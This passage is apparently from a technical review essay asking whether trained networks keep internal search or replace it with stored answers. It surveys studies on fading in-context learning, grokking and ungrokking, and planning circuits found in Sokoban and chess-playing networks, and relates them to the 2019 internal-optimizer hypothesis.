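Search could disappear from a network in a similar way. Gradient descent corrects a weight only when a small change to it would affect the score. If heuristics already determine the answer in every training case, nothing corrects the weights used for search. Training still changes the ones that other computations share, and weight decay shrinks the rest. If decay removes 0.01 percent of a weight at each step, 37 percent is left after 10,000 steps and less than 1 percent after 50,000.

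Another difference makes networks less likely to replace search. In Logan's race the faster route wins, but in an ordinary forward pass, finishing before a search gives a heuristic no advantage. Soar also builds each chunk from a record of the search that produced it, while gradient descent works from errors in the output. A network whose search already gives the right answers makes few errors, so there is little pressure to store those answers as well. A time penalty would add that pressure, so human practice is a better model for training with a time penalty than for training without one.

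People and networks also begin with different abilities. Anderson took weak methods as given, and Soar begins with a general ability to search. A network begins with random weights and has no search to compile. If gradient descent finds useful heuristics first, the finished network may resemble a practised expert without ever having searched for answers. Human practice is therefore less direct evidence than experiments on small networks in which working out an answer from the current input competes with recalling it from the weights.

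Losing search would also have different consequences for a network. When the puzzles got harder, the child could go back to trial and error and learn from the results. A network's weights normally stay fixed after training, so if heuristics had completely replaced its search, it could not go back to searching.

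## Small networks that switch between working out answers and recalling them

Researchers can watch a network switch from one way of answering to another by training a small transformer on a task with two solutions. The input is usually a series of pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a final picture for the network to label. If an earlier picture shows the same character, the network can find it and copy its label. This is called *in-context learning* because the network works out the answer from examples in the input, with no change to its weights. If each character keeps the same label throughout training, the network can also store the labels in its weights and ignore the examples, which is called *in-weights learning*.

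Both methods give the right answer in training, so researchers need separate tests to tell them apart. To test in-context learning, they randomly label two familiar characters 0 and 1 for each input. A network that relies on stored labels can then only guess. To test in-weights learning, they leave the final character out of the examples, so the network has no label to copy.

Copying a label is much simpler than planning a route through a maze. These experiments are still relevant to the compilation claim because the network can either do some work at run time or store the results, and researchers can change one kind of efficiency pressure at a time.

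### In-context learning that fades

Earlier experiments on this task had found conditions that strongly encouraged in-context learning, but they ended after about 500,000 training steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. Their standard network had 12 layers and learned 1,600 characters from 20 pictures of each. Every input contained eight labelled pictures, three of which showed the character that the network had to label. In-context learning peaked and then faded, while accuracy on the recall test slowly rose. Training loss kept falling throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the change.

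Making the network deeper had no consistent effect. In-context learning peaked lower in an 18-layer network than in the 12-layer one, and declined at a similar rate in both. Widening the network, so that more information could pass between layers, raised the peak and slowed the decline. When the researchers trained networks on data that allowed only one of the two methods, extra width consistently improved recall but not in-context learning. They inferred that the two methods compete for space and that a wider network has more room for both.

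The data also affected how long in-context learning lasted. With the total fixed at 256,000 pictures, in-context learning peaked higher and declined more slowly with 12,800 characters of 20 pictures each than with 1,600 characters of 160 pictures each. Making some characters moderately more common than others delayed the peak and slowed the decline, but a very uneven mix prevented in-context learning from appearing. Language has many words, most of them rare, and Singh and colleagues suggested that this may be why nobody had yet reported the same fading in large language models.

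Singh and colleagues conjectured that training replaces copying with recall, even when copying gives the right label every time, because the training loss also depends on confidence. A transformer looks up earlier parts of its input with an operation called attention, which spreads some weight over every position, so a copied label usually gets slightly less than full probability. Suppose copying gives the correct label a probability of 99 percent and recall gives it 99.99 percent. The losses are then about 0.01 and 0.0001, so gradient descent can still lower the loss by moving from copying to recall.

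The network runs all 12 layers whichever method it uses, so run time doesn't figure in this explanation. The 2019 hypothesis of Hubinger and colleagues predicts that a time penalty will move work from run time into the weights. Work did move that way here, but for a different reason.

### A replacement built from the same parts

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, repeated the experiment with a two-layer transformer that was simple enough to examine internally. It learned 12,800 characters, and each input contained only two labelled pictures before the one it had to label. In-context learning again appeared and faded, but pure recall didn't replace it. The finished network did little better than chance when the correct label was missing from the input, but when the label was present, even next to the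 wrong picture, the network chose it over the other label 98.7 percent of the time.

Suppose that in training, character X always has the label 24 and Y always has 25. A test input pairs X with 25 and Y with 24, then shows X again. An in-context learner answers 25, as the network did early in training. Later the network answered 24, using the input only to narrow the choice to two labels and its weights to choose between them. The researchers call this hybrid strategy *context-constrained in-weights learning*. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, as the network shifted from in-context learning to the hybrid.

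Most of the mechanism stayed the same. During in-context learning, the first layer attached each picture to the label after it, and the second layer found the label whose attached picture matched the final one. Later, the first layer stopped looking at the preceding picture. Singh and colleagues believe that it instead attached to each label a stored representation of the character paired with it in training, though they could not verify this directly. The second layer still looked for a match. When they put the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network, all but the very earliest behaved almost exactly as before.

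The shared layer also helps explain why in-context learning appears even though training later replaces it. A new network learned very slowly on data that only in-context learning could solve, but it learned quickly once the researchers gave it the finished second layer from a network trained on the ordinary task. The developing hybrid had evidently been helping in-context learning form. If the hybrid was already complete, in-context learning never appeared, even when the researchers switched to data that normally produced it.

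They summarised this in a small mathematical model. Leaving out the details of each term, the loss is

(L₁ + μ) × L₂ + competition

where L₁ is the error of the in-context mechanism and L₂ is the error of the hybrid. The two mechanisms share some of their parts, and the last term penalises having both at once. If μ is zero, either mechanism can bring the product to zero, and the one that forms faster stays. If μ is 0.1, perfect in-context learning still leaves a loss of 0.1 × L₂, so training goes on improving the hybrid until it takes over.

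Based on the model, Singh and colleagues tried to preserve in-context learning by removing its remaining disadvantage. In the ordinary task, the matching example is a different picture of the same character. They used the same picture instead, which is easier to match, and in-context learning persisted in the small network. It also showed no sign of declining in the 12-layer network from 2023. A slight difference in how well the two strategies fitted the data had therefore decided which one survived.

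The hybrid did not save any computation either. Finding a match and copying its label normally takes two layers, and the researchers showed that a one-layer network can learn the hybrid. But the two-layer network still used both layers. When the researchers cut the first layer's contribution to what the second layer used for matching, accuracy fell from 98.7 to 57.5 percent. A penalty on the number of layers used would have favored dropping the first layer, but training did not include one.

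### When each strategy wins

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, explain the switch with a gate that chooses between two predictors. The output for an input x is

α(x) g(x) + (1 − α(x)) h(x)

where g recalls a stored answer, h works from the examples in the input, and α(x) is a number between 0 and 1 that says how far to rely on recall. The gate learns to favour whichever predictor has had the lower loss on inputs like x.

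The two predictors improve differently. The in-context predictor averages the labels of similar examples, so irrelevant examples leave it with some error however long training lasts. The stored answer starts out unreliable and improves each time the same item comes up. With C possible labels, its loss exceeds the best achievable by roughly

((C − 1)/2) × (ln N)/N

after N encounters with the item. For ten labels, this is about 1.04 after ten encounters, 0.21 after 100 and 0.03 after 1,000. If distracting examples give the in-context predictor an excess loss of 0.1, recall overtakes it after about 250 encounters. An item that makes up 1 percent of the training data reaches that point after 25,000 inputs, and an item that makes up one in 100,000 needs 25 million.

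Logan's theory of human practice also says that each encounter with a problem strengthens memory, but in his theory the answer comes from whichever is faster, working it out or recalling it. These small networks instead use the more accurate method, as in Daw and colleagues' account of habits in rats.

Experiments with full transformers mostly confirmed this. Chan and colleagues trained small networks on five common classes, which made up 90 percent of the data, and five rare ones. In-context learning disappeared sooner for the common classes, so for a time the network recalled answers for common items and worked them out for rare ones. In-context learning lasted longer with 95 rare classes instead of five. Doubling the noise in the items made recall harder, and in-context learning then persisted up to the largest training set, which had about a million examples.

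They also tested Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion weights, by training it further on eight questions about where particular people live, half of them with invented names and cities. Before this training, if the prompt said that someone lived in the imaginary city of Kjheergg, the model always gave that city as its answer. Afterwards it sometimes gave the memorised city instead. The test is too small to show how often this happens in ordinary training, but it shows that newly memorised answers can override information in the prompt.

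The gate doesn't fully explain the 2023 result, because both methods could in principle solve that task equally well. Chan and colleagues did not resolve that case.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty for complexity. One of its tasks is to predict the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn. If training used only a few urns, a network can store the mix of colours in each, work out from the draws so far which urn it has, and predict from the stored mix. It can instead predict from a count of the colours drawn so far, which works for any urn. The first strategy has a lower loss on the training urns, especially after only a few draws, but its description gets longer with every urn.

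Their formula for the log-odds that the network uses the memorising strategy is

γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

where N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the memorising strategy's average loss is, and ΔK is how much more complex it is. (The α here is a constant that describes how learning slows down, not the gate.) Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network counts. As evidence builds up, the first term grows, and once it exceeds ΔK the network mostly memorises.

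With the invented values γ = 1, α = 0.5, ΔL = 0.1 and ΔK = 20, the switch comes after 40,000 steps. If more urns double ΔK, it comes after 160,000. If they also halve ΔL, because a large collection of urns starts to resemble all possible urns, it comes after 640,000. Wurgaft and colleagues did find that the time to the switch grew faster than in proportion to the number of tasks. With three fitted constants, their formula closely predicted the outputs of transformers in three kinds of task. In one of these, linear regression, it explained 97 percent of the variation on average.

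The formula penalises description length, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs and taking the smallest file. A list of urns takes more space than a rule for counting, so pressure towards short descriptions favours working the answer out, at least until the stored answers fit well enough to outweigh it. The pressure was weaker in wider networks, which memorised more.

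### How many different tasks it takes

If variety makes answers harder to store, a network may stop relying on stored answers once the number of tasks is large enough. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) measured such a threshold in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. In their experiment, a task is a hidden list of eight numbers. Each target is the sum of eight inputs weighted by those numbers, plus noise. The transformer receives up to 16 examples and has to predict the targets. The researchers chose how many hidden lists appeared in training.

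One study compared a transformer with two ideal predictors. The first has access to every training task and gives most weight to those that best fit the examples. The second uses ridge regression, a standard formula for fitting a linear relationship to noisy data, and works as well on new tasks as on training tasks. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first predictor and did poorly on new tasks. With many more, its predictions came close to those of ridge regression.

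To locate the threshold, the researchers increased the number of examples of each task without adding new tasks. The extra examples moved the transformer towards the memorising predictor when the number of tasks was below the threshold, and towards ridge regression when it was above. The threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks in an eight-layer network, and between 2,048 and 4,096 in a smaller four-layer network, where training four times as long didn't change it. Above the threshold, the network generalised even though memorising would have given a lower training loss.

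The threshold rose from roughly 16,000 tasks with eight hidden numbers to 33,000 with 16 and 66,000 with 32, more slowly than the range of possible tasks, which grows exponentially. This agrees in direction with the 2019 task-diversity formula, which predicts more work at run time as tasks become more varied.

Wurgaft and colleagues found that, on their urn task, even networks trained on a large number of urns drifted slowly towards memorisation. They therefore disputed the idea that training above the threshold only ever moves a network towards the general solution. They suggested that the threshold may partly reflect how long researchers are willing to train, though a network might never switch if the two strategies gave nearly the same predictions.

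In a later study, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found two thresholds. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols, where a table set the probability of each symbol following another. To predict the next symbol, the network could either memorise the training tables and recognise which one had produced the sequence, or look back at what had followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence, which works for any table.

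With fewer than about 94 tables, the network memorised them without first learning the general method for pairs of symbols. Above 94 it learned that method, but with enough further training it could still switch to memorising. The time before this switch grew steeply with the number of tables, and Gibson and colleagues extrapolated from a fitted curve to estimate that it would become infinite at about 7,000. On that curve, a network with 6,000 tables takes four times as long to switch as one with 5,000.

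The lower threshold depended on which circuit formed first. It roughly doubled when the researchers made the network learn the general method more slowly, without changing its design, and rose about tenfold when they made memorisation easier by giving part of the network information about which table was in use. With close to 94 tables, the starting weights alone could determine which method the network learned. The upper threshold seems to reflect how many tables the network can store. It matches the threshold Raventós and colleagues found better than the lower one does, because theirs did not change with longer training and was higher in the larger network.

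### Why a penalty on weights can favour the general solution

Penalising large weights had the opposite effect from what one might expect given the compilation claim. In 2023 experiments by Singh and colleagues, a moderate penalty stopped in-context learning from fading for as long as they trained, and in-weights learning faded instead. Too strong a penalty damaged both. Applying the penalty only to the attention layers didn't help, but applying it to the layers that probably stored the labels did. Raventós and colleagues likewise found that stronger weight decay lowered the number of tasks needed for general in-context learning, though overall performance got worse.

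Weight decay can erode a procedure that a network rarely needs. Here in-context learning was worth keeping because the network could use it on every training input, and this one procedure could handle all 1,600 characters.

The same competition occurs in *grokking*, where a network first memorises its training examples and much later, often suddenly, learns a general solution. The standard task is addition on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 is 7. A network trained on some of the 12,769 possible sums may soon get all of those right and almost all the rest wrong. If training continues, it can eventually get them all right.

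Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the general solution is slower to learn but needs smaller weights. With weight decay, training minimises

prediction error + (λ/2) × (sum of squared weights)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. They call a circuit efficient if it gives confident answers with small weights. Once a network has memorised its examples, it can still reduce its total loss by strengthening the general circuit and shrinking the memorising one.

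Which circuit is more efficient depends on the size of the dataset. The memorising circuit has to store each extra example, but the general circuit doesn't change. Suppose, for illustration, that memorising adds 0.1 to the sum of squared weights per example, and that an equally confident general circuit needs 200 in total. The memorising circuit has the smaller sum when there are fewer than 2,000 examples. λ multiplies both sums, so it doesn't affect this threshold.

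This led Varma and colleagues to predict a reversal that nobody had reported, which they called *ungrokking*. They trained a network on all the sums until it got them all right, then continued training on only a small part of the same data. When that part was below a critical size, the network's accuracy on the other sums fell to almost zero. The strength of weight decay did not affect the critical size. Training on fewer familiar examples, without any new task, was therefore enough to make the network lose a general ability. Near the critical size, a few networks got stuck with a mixture of the two solutions, and one of these reached 83 percent accuracy.

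They thought the same account might explain the effect of weight decay on in-context learning, since copying from a matching example works for any number of characters. If so, pressure to reduce weights favours working out answers at run time when there is a lot to remember, and storing them when there is little. But the general circuit for clock addition calculates the sum directly with trigonometry, without comparing candidates, so it isn't an internal optimizer.

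### Later tests of the efficiency account

Measurements in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fit the idea that the general solution uses smaller weights. By the time networks grokked, the overall size of their weights (the square root of the sum of squares) had typically fallen to 42 percent of its value when they finished memorising, which reduces the weight-decay penalty by more than 80 percent. In the paper's fitted formula, doubling the amount of data cuts the time to grokking by about 75 percent, doubling the strength of weight decay cuts it by about 36 percent, and doubling the measure of network size cuts it by only 17 percent.

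The speed of learning matters as well as efficiency. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, compared how long two-layer transformers took to memorise random answers with how long they took to learn clock division. Memorising took about 37 passes through the data when the answers filled a tenth of a network's estimated capacity, and about 1,000 when they filled four tenths. Small networks often learned the general solution before they could memorise, even when they had room to store every answer. Large networks memorised first and generalised later. The network size at which the two learning times were equal only roughly matched the size at which a delay between memorising and generalising appeared, with a consistent offset.

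A network that generalises immediately never has stored answers to replace, much as search may never form if heuristics develop first.

The strongest challenge comes from *When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025), which describes networks that grokked without weight decay while their weights grew, and concludes that weight size can't be the main explanation. But these networks were trained to match the outputs of a network that had already grokked a similar task, which gave them information that ordinary training labels don't contain. Networks trained on the labels alone, with 30 percent of the data and no weight decay, didn't grok in 15,000 steps.

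The result does show that shrinking weights aren't necessary for grokking. Varma and colleagues had already conceded this, because earlier researchers had seen networks grok without weight decay, though more slowly. They suggested that gradient descent has some other bias towards efficient circuits that adds to the effect of weight decay. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) lists other properties that researchers have linked to grokking, including how many of a network's connections matter and how much structure its weight matrices contain.

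*When Data Falls Short* also puts the minimum data for grokking at about 25 percent of the possible examples. Varma and colleagues saw some networks generalise when trained on 12 to 16 percent, sometimes after millions of passes through the data. The 25 percent figure may therefore reflect shorter training as much as a real limit.

Without weight decay, a general solution may not last. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports networks that grokked and then lost the ability to generalise after very long training on the same data. Ungrokking can't explain this, since the dataset never shrank. It looks more like the fading of in-context learning, which also happened without a weight penalty or any change in the data.

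High test scores can also be misleading. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) describes networks whose behaviour showed grokking even though the expected general circuit had not formed. Where the circuit did form, it transferred poorly to new facts. The experiments used transformers that reuse the same weights in several layers, so these findings may not apply to standard transformers. They are still a reason to look inside a network before concluding that it has replaced recall with a general method.

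### Whether in-context learning is internal optimization

In-context learning would matter more to the debate about internal optimizers if a network learned from its examples by optimizing something. Millidge mentioned a proposal that the network runs several steps of gradient descent across its layers. To fit y = wx to the example x = 2, y = 6, it could start from w = 0 and reduce the error in steps, with w moving to 1.2, then 1.92, and approaching 3. Raventós and colleagues noted that other researchers had worked out weights with which a transformer could do this for linear regression, but that more experiments were needed to show whether trained transformers resemble these designs.

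*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends the proposal to classification, suggesting that transformers may use a form of gradient descent that compares examples by similarity. Its main training setup gives each of about 410 million inputs its own rule for assigning labels, far too many rules to memorise. Training like this could show what in-context learning does when a model can't recall answers instead.

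*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that running part of a transformer with some context gives the same output as running it without the context after a small, structured change to its weights. This makes the comparison with learning more exact. But a change in weights is optimization only if something selects it for improving an objective, and the equivalence alone doesn't establish that.

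Matching an optimizer's answers also doesn't show that a network is running one. In the example, dividing xy by x² gives w = 3 without repeated steps. Ridge regression also has a direct formula, so a transformer that matches its predictions could be calculating the formula, approximating it by gradient descent, or doing something else. Gibson and colleagues found that the circuit their networks used for memorising can, in some designs, also produce ideal general predictions, so two different mechanisms could give the same answers.

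Where researchers have traced the circuits, they have mostly found mechanisms simpler than an internal optimizer. The character-labelling network in the 2025 study matched a picture and copied a label. Gibson and colleagues' general circuit found earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averaged what came next. Neither mechanism requires the network to represent an objective and optimize it, so neither meets the 2019 definition of an internal optimizer. Regression is a better candidate, because reducing the error on the examples would be a real objective, though a narrow one. Even in that case, gradient descent would make a single series of corrections, which is closer to what Demski calls control than to selection among candidates.

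The memorising strategy may have more in common with search than the general one does. The ideal memorising predictor for regression scores every stored task by how well it fits the examples, then combines the tasks' predictions according to those scores. A trained network may take a shortcut to the same answer. But if it did score each task, switching from the general strategy to the memorising one would increase the amount of selection at run time, even as more of the answer came from the weights.

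## Planning inside networks trained to play games

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Sokoban therefore requires foresight, unlike copying a label from an earlier example. A program can also generate endless new levels, so the puzzle resembles the randomised mazes that Vendrov treated as an exception to his argument against search.

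### A network trained without a planner

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on 900,000 computer-generated levels with four boxes each. They gave it no planning algorithm and no description of the rules. It learned by reinforcement, which means that it tried moves and training made the ones that led to more reward more likely. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 point for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every move.

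The network keeps a grid of numbers that matches the layout of the board. Three layers update this grid in turn, and the network runs all three layers three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of sequential computation. The grid carries over between moves, so the network can continue an unfinished computation after it moves.

After a billion moves of training, the network solved 99 percent of levels it had never seen. A large feed-forward network solved 96 percent, and a system with a built-in procedure for simulating future moves solved 84 percent. When Guez and colleagues gave the network extra time by making it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, its success on a harder set rose by about 5 percent. A simpler recurrent network showed no such gain.

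The network was much faster than explicit search. A version with nine separate layers solved 80 percent of the hardest levels in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small version of the network solved 94 percent in ten hours.

Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour. They tested whether the network could handle new levels, learn from little data and do better with extra time. A large set of heuristics that gave better results when applied repeatedly might pass the same tests.

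### Reading and editing the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of a network of the same design, which solved 97.3 percent of unseen levels. They counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

The researchers looked for plans using *probes*, small models trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). For each square, one set of probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either could also predict "never". Each probe received only the 32 activations for its own square in one layer and had 160 weights, too few to work out a solution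 by itself.

The probes for boxes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 in the middle layer, on a scale where 1 means that a probe detected every push in a given direction with no false alarms. Similar probes given only the contents of the square scored between 0 and 0.31. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stored its plan as a numbered list of moves, such as "left in three steps' time". Much larger probes predicted these moves only slightly better from the network's activations than from the board. The plan seems to be a map of what will happen on each square that doesn't record when it will happen.

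When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows formed paths between boxes and targets. Several paths grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, so they compared the algorithm to parallel bidirectional search. Searching from both ends can take much less computation. If every position has four possible moves and the solution takes eight moves, a search from one end may have to cover 65,536 sequences, while two four-move searches cover 512 in total.

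Some paths also changed when they didn't work. In one level, the arrows first showed a box moving along a short route that was blocked, then along a longer one. Bush and colleagues took this as a sign that the network was evaluating its plans, though they based this interpretation on examples they picked out by eye.

Extra time improved the plans themselves. During five forced pauses, which gave the network 15 more runs through its layers, the arrows predicted its later actions more and more accurately. Another test used 200 levels in which a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target blocks the corridor. The network failed all 200 levels when it had to move at once, but solved the vast majority after a few pauses.

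To test whether the plans affected behaviour, the researchers edited them in levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and added an arrow pointing along the long one. An edit succeeded if the network then finished the level by the long route. Edits to the player's path succeeded in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the layer, and edits to a box's route succeeded in 56 to 81 percent. Edits using random patterns of similar size succeeded about 30 percent of the time for the player and between 4 and 32 percent for the box.

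The plans appeared early in training. Bush and colleagues examined the network after every million moves for the first 50 million. The more accurately their probes could read the network's plans, the more extra levels it solved when it had time to pause.

### Paying for time to plan

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network for two billion moves. The network lost 0.1 points for each move, and their probe for boxes predicted over 90 percent of pushes 50 moves in advance.

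The network sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box. It made 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels, and most started within the first five moves. The cycles seem to give the network time to plan. Its plans improved faster during cycles than at comparable moments outside them, and letting it pause for six steps at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early cycles.

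The penalty on moves therefore works as a time penalty, since the network can compute more only by taking more steps. Training still preserved the extra computation. Six steps of pacing lose 0.6 points and finishing a level earns 10, so pacing is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by six percentage points. A smaller increase can be enough, because the network keeps losing points on an unsolved level until time runs out.

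Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) also trained networks that could stand still for a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.1 per step, while the penalty for walking stayed at 0.1. As the penalty for standing still fell, the networks stood still more and walked in fewer circles, but the total number of steps they spent on the two stayed roughly constant. Halving the penalty for extra computation therefore did not lead them to use more of it. Of these studies, this comes closest to testing the 2019 hypothesis about time penalties, but it covers a narrow range, and nobody raised the penalty to see when the networks would stop walking in circles.

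### The circuit that builds the plan

The probes showed where the plan was but not how the network computed it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of that computation from the network's weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, a high number represents part of a path. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

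The network begins a plan by placing high numbers beside the boxes, the player and the targets. One group of weights then extends each path in a straight line, one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Weaker weights let a path turn, so it tends to turn only when it can't go straight on. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which the weights that extend paths also carry back along a path that has hit a wall. This erases the end of the path and lets another one grow, which is a form of backtracking.

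If two paths leave a square in different directions, each weakens the other until only the stronger remains. The researchers built a level in which a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appeared at first, but within two moves the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

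To test their labels for the channels, the researchers cleared what the path channels had stored from earlier moves, and the network's solve rate fell by 57.6 percent. Clearing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, while clearing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 percent. The researchers found the same kinds of weights in four other networks trained from different starting points.

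This planner relies heavily on precomputation. The weights that extend a path store how each move changes a box's position, and the same weights apply to every square of every level. The network learns these weights during training and uses them at run time to build a route it has never followed before. johnswentworth's efficient search divides the work in a similar way.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, with a planning process and a learned measure of value. The learned measure of value is harder to establish. Path activations behave somewhat like values, since targets raise them, obstacles lower them and the network chooses the path with the highest activation. But they don't reflect the length of a route, even though training penalised every move. The network usually chooses short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the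 researchers used this to make it choose a longer one.

A year earlier, much the same group had reported, with low confidence, that the network did not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. The circuit is compatible with that finding because it makes fragments of routes compete square by square and never scores a complete route. The network is therefore a borderline case under the 2019 definition. It fits the broad sense of search much better, although it can plan for only one kind of goal.

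### Chess networks that imitate search

In Sokoban the planning formed inside the network. Chess programs such as AlphaZero begin with a search that programmers wrote, and training tries to compile its results into a network. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) describes the procedure. For each position, the network estimates who will win and gives every legal move a probability. The tree search uses these estimates to decide which lines of play to simulate, and the program then chooses a move according to how often the search visited it. Leaving out a penalty on large weights, training minimises

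(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where z is the result of the game, v is the result the network predicted, π(a) is the share of the search's visits that went to move a, and p(a) is the probability the network gave that move before the search began.

Suppose 300 of 400 simulations go through one move, so π is 0.75, but the network had given that move a probability of only 0.25. The move then adds 1.04 to the loss, compared with 0.22 if the network learns to give it 0.75. The next search starts from this better estimate and can search deeper, which gives the network a better target to imitate.

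The network can play without the search by choosing the move it gives the highest probability. It can also use its other output, the predicted result, to compare the positions after each legal move, which is a search one move deep. Ruoss and colleagues tested both methods in their tournament, along with three sizes of their own transformer, which compares legal moves in a similar way.

| System | Most probable move | Comparing legal moves | With full search |
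|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Transformer, 9 million weights | – | 2025 | – |
| Transformer, 136 million weights | – | 2259 | – |
| Transformer, 270 million weights | – | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish, which supplied the transformers' training values | – | – | 2711 |

The first column best shows how much of the search has been compiled into the network during training, because the network runs only once per move. Full search adds 693 Elo points for AlphaZero and 566 for Leela. With a gap of 566 points, the stronger player should score about 96 percent. The larger transformers imitated Stockfish better, but the gains shrank. Going from 9 to 136 million weights added 234 points, and then doubling the size added 40.

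The gap is similar in Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that the network of KataGo, a leading Go program, plays like a weak professional without search. Searching with eight simulations per move adds about 325 rating points, and 512 simulations add about 1,762, which puts the program more than 600 points above the best human. Doubling the amount of search added roughly the same number of points whether the network was strong or weak, so search did not become less useful as the network improved.

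Part of the gap may come from the training method. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) argues that search prevents AlphaZero's network from learning a general rule for choosing moves. The network only has to guide the search well enough for the combined system to win, so it never learns the best policy for playing without search. A modified training method produced a network that was considerably stronger without search and just as strong with it. The original network's score without search may therefore understate what it could learn with different training.

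### Look-ahead inside Leela

A network that plays without a tree search may still do some searching internally. One of the 2019 paper's co-authors suspected that AlphaZero's network did. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for such searching in a version of Leela's network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights that stores a separate set of activations for each of the board's 64 squares.

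In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. A player who looks ahead chooses the knight move because it leads to checkmate on h4 two turns later. If the network does the same, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of first move.

The researchers tested this by making a small change to each position, such as adding a piece, that altered Leela's choice of move but hardly affected a weaker network. They ran Leela on both versions and copied the activations for one square from the altered position into the run on the original. If Leela's output got much worse, the replaced activations had held information used to produce that output.

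In the tenth layer, replacing the activations for the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect, enough on average to reduce the probability of the right first move from 50 percent to 13. Replacing those for the most important square with no obvious role in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50 percent to about 37.

Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often passes information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Of its 4,096 connections between squares, removing just the one between those two could reduce a 50 percent probability of choosing the correct move to 18 percent or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the other 4,095 together. Other components followed the moves of particular pieces, including 22 for knights, and seemed to help the network compute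 what a piece could do after a future move. A small probe could predict the third move correctly 92 percent of the time.

These results apply to a carefully chosen set of positions. From 900,000 puzzles, the researchers kept only the roughly 22,500 that Leela could solve and the weaker network couldn't. In 83 percent of these, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47 percent of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker in the other 17 percent. Jenner and colleagues did not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

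Search also requires considering alternatives, not just looking ahead along one line of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work and found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, using similar mechanisms for different distances. Cruz also found evidence that Leela considers several possible sequences, though how it does so varied greatly between positions.

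Finding look-ahead in a network doesn't show that the look-ahead determines the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors (expectations about which moves are likely) can override look-ahead in Leela. It suggests that Ruoss and colleagues' transformers may have the same conflict, because their design is similar. Habit similarly overrode planning in the heavily trained rats.

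Imitation therefore seems to have moved some search into Leela's network and replaced some with stored judgement, but nobody has measured how much of each. The network can't contain anything close to the full search, because the complete program runs the network hundreds of times and a single run has to do without the rest. Still, examining a few well-chosen lines of play might account for much of the network's success on difficult puzzles.

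### Whether planning fades

If efficiency pressure replaces search with learned heuristics, planning should form and then shrink as training continues. Taufeeque and colleagues ran the closest test of this in 2024, measuring how much eight penalty-free pauses helped the Sokoban network at different points in training. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million moves, and it grew a little until about 200 million. After that, the benefit held steady on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones.

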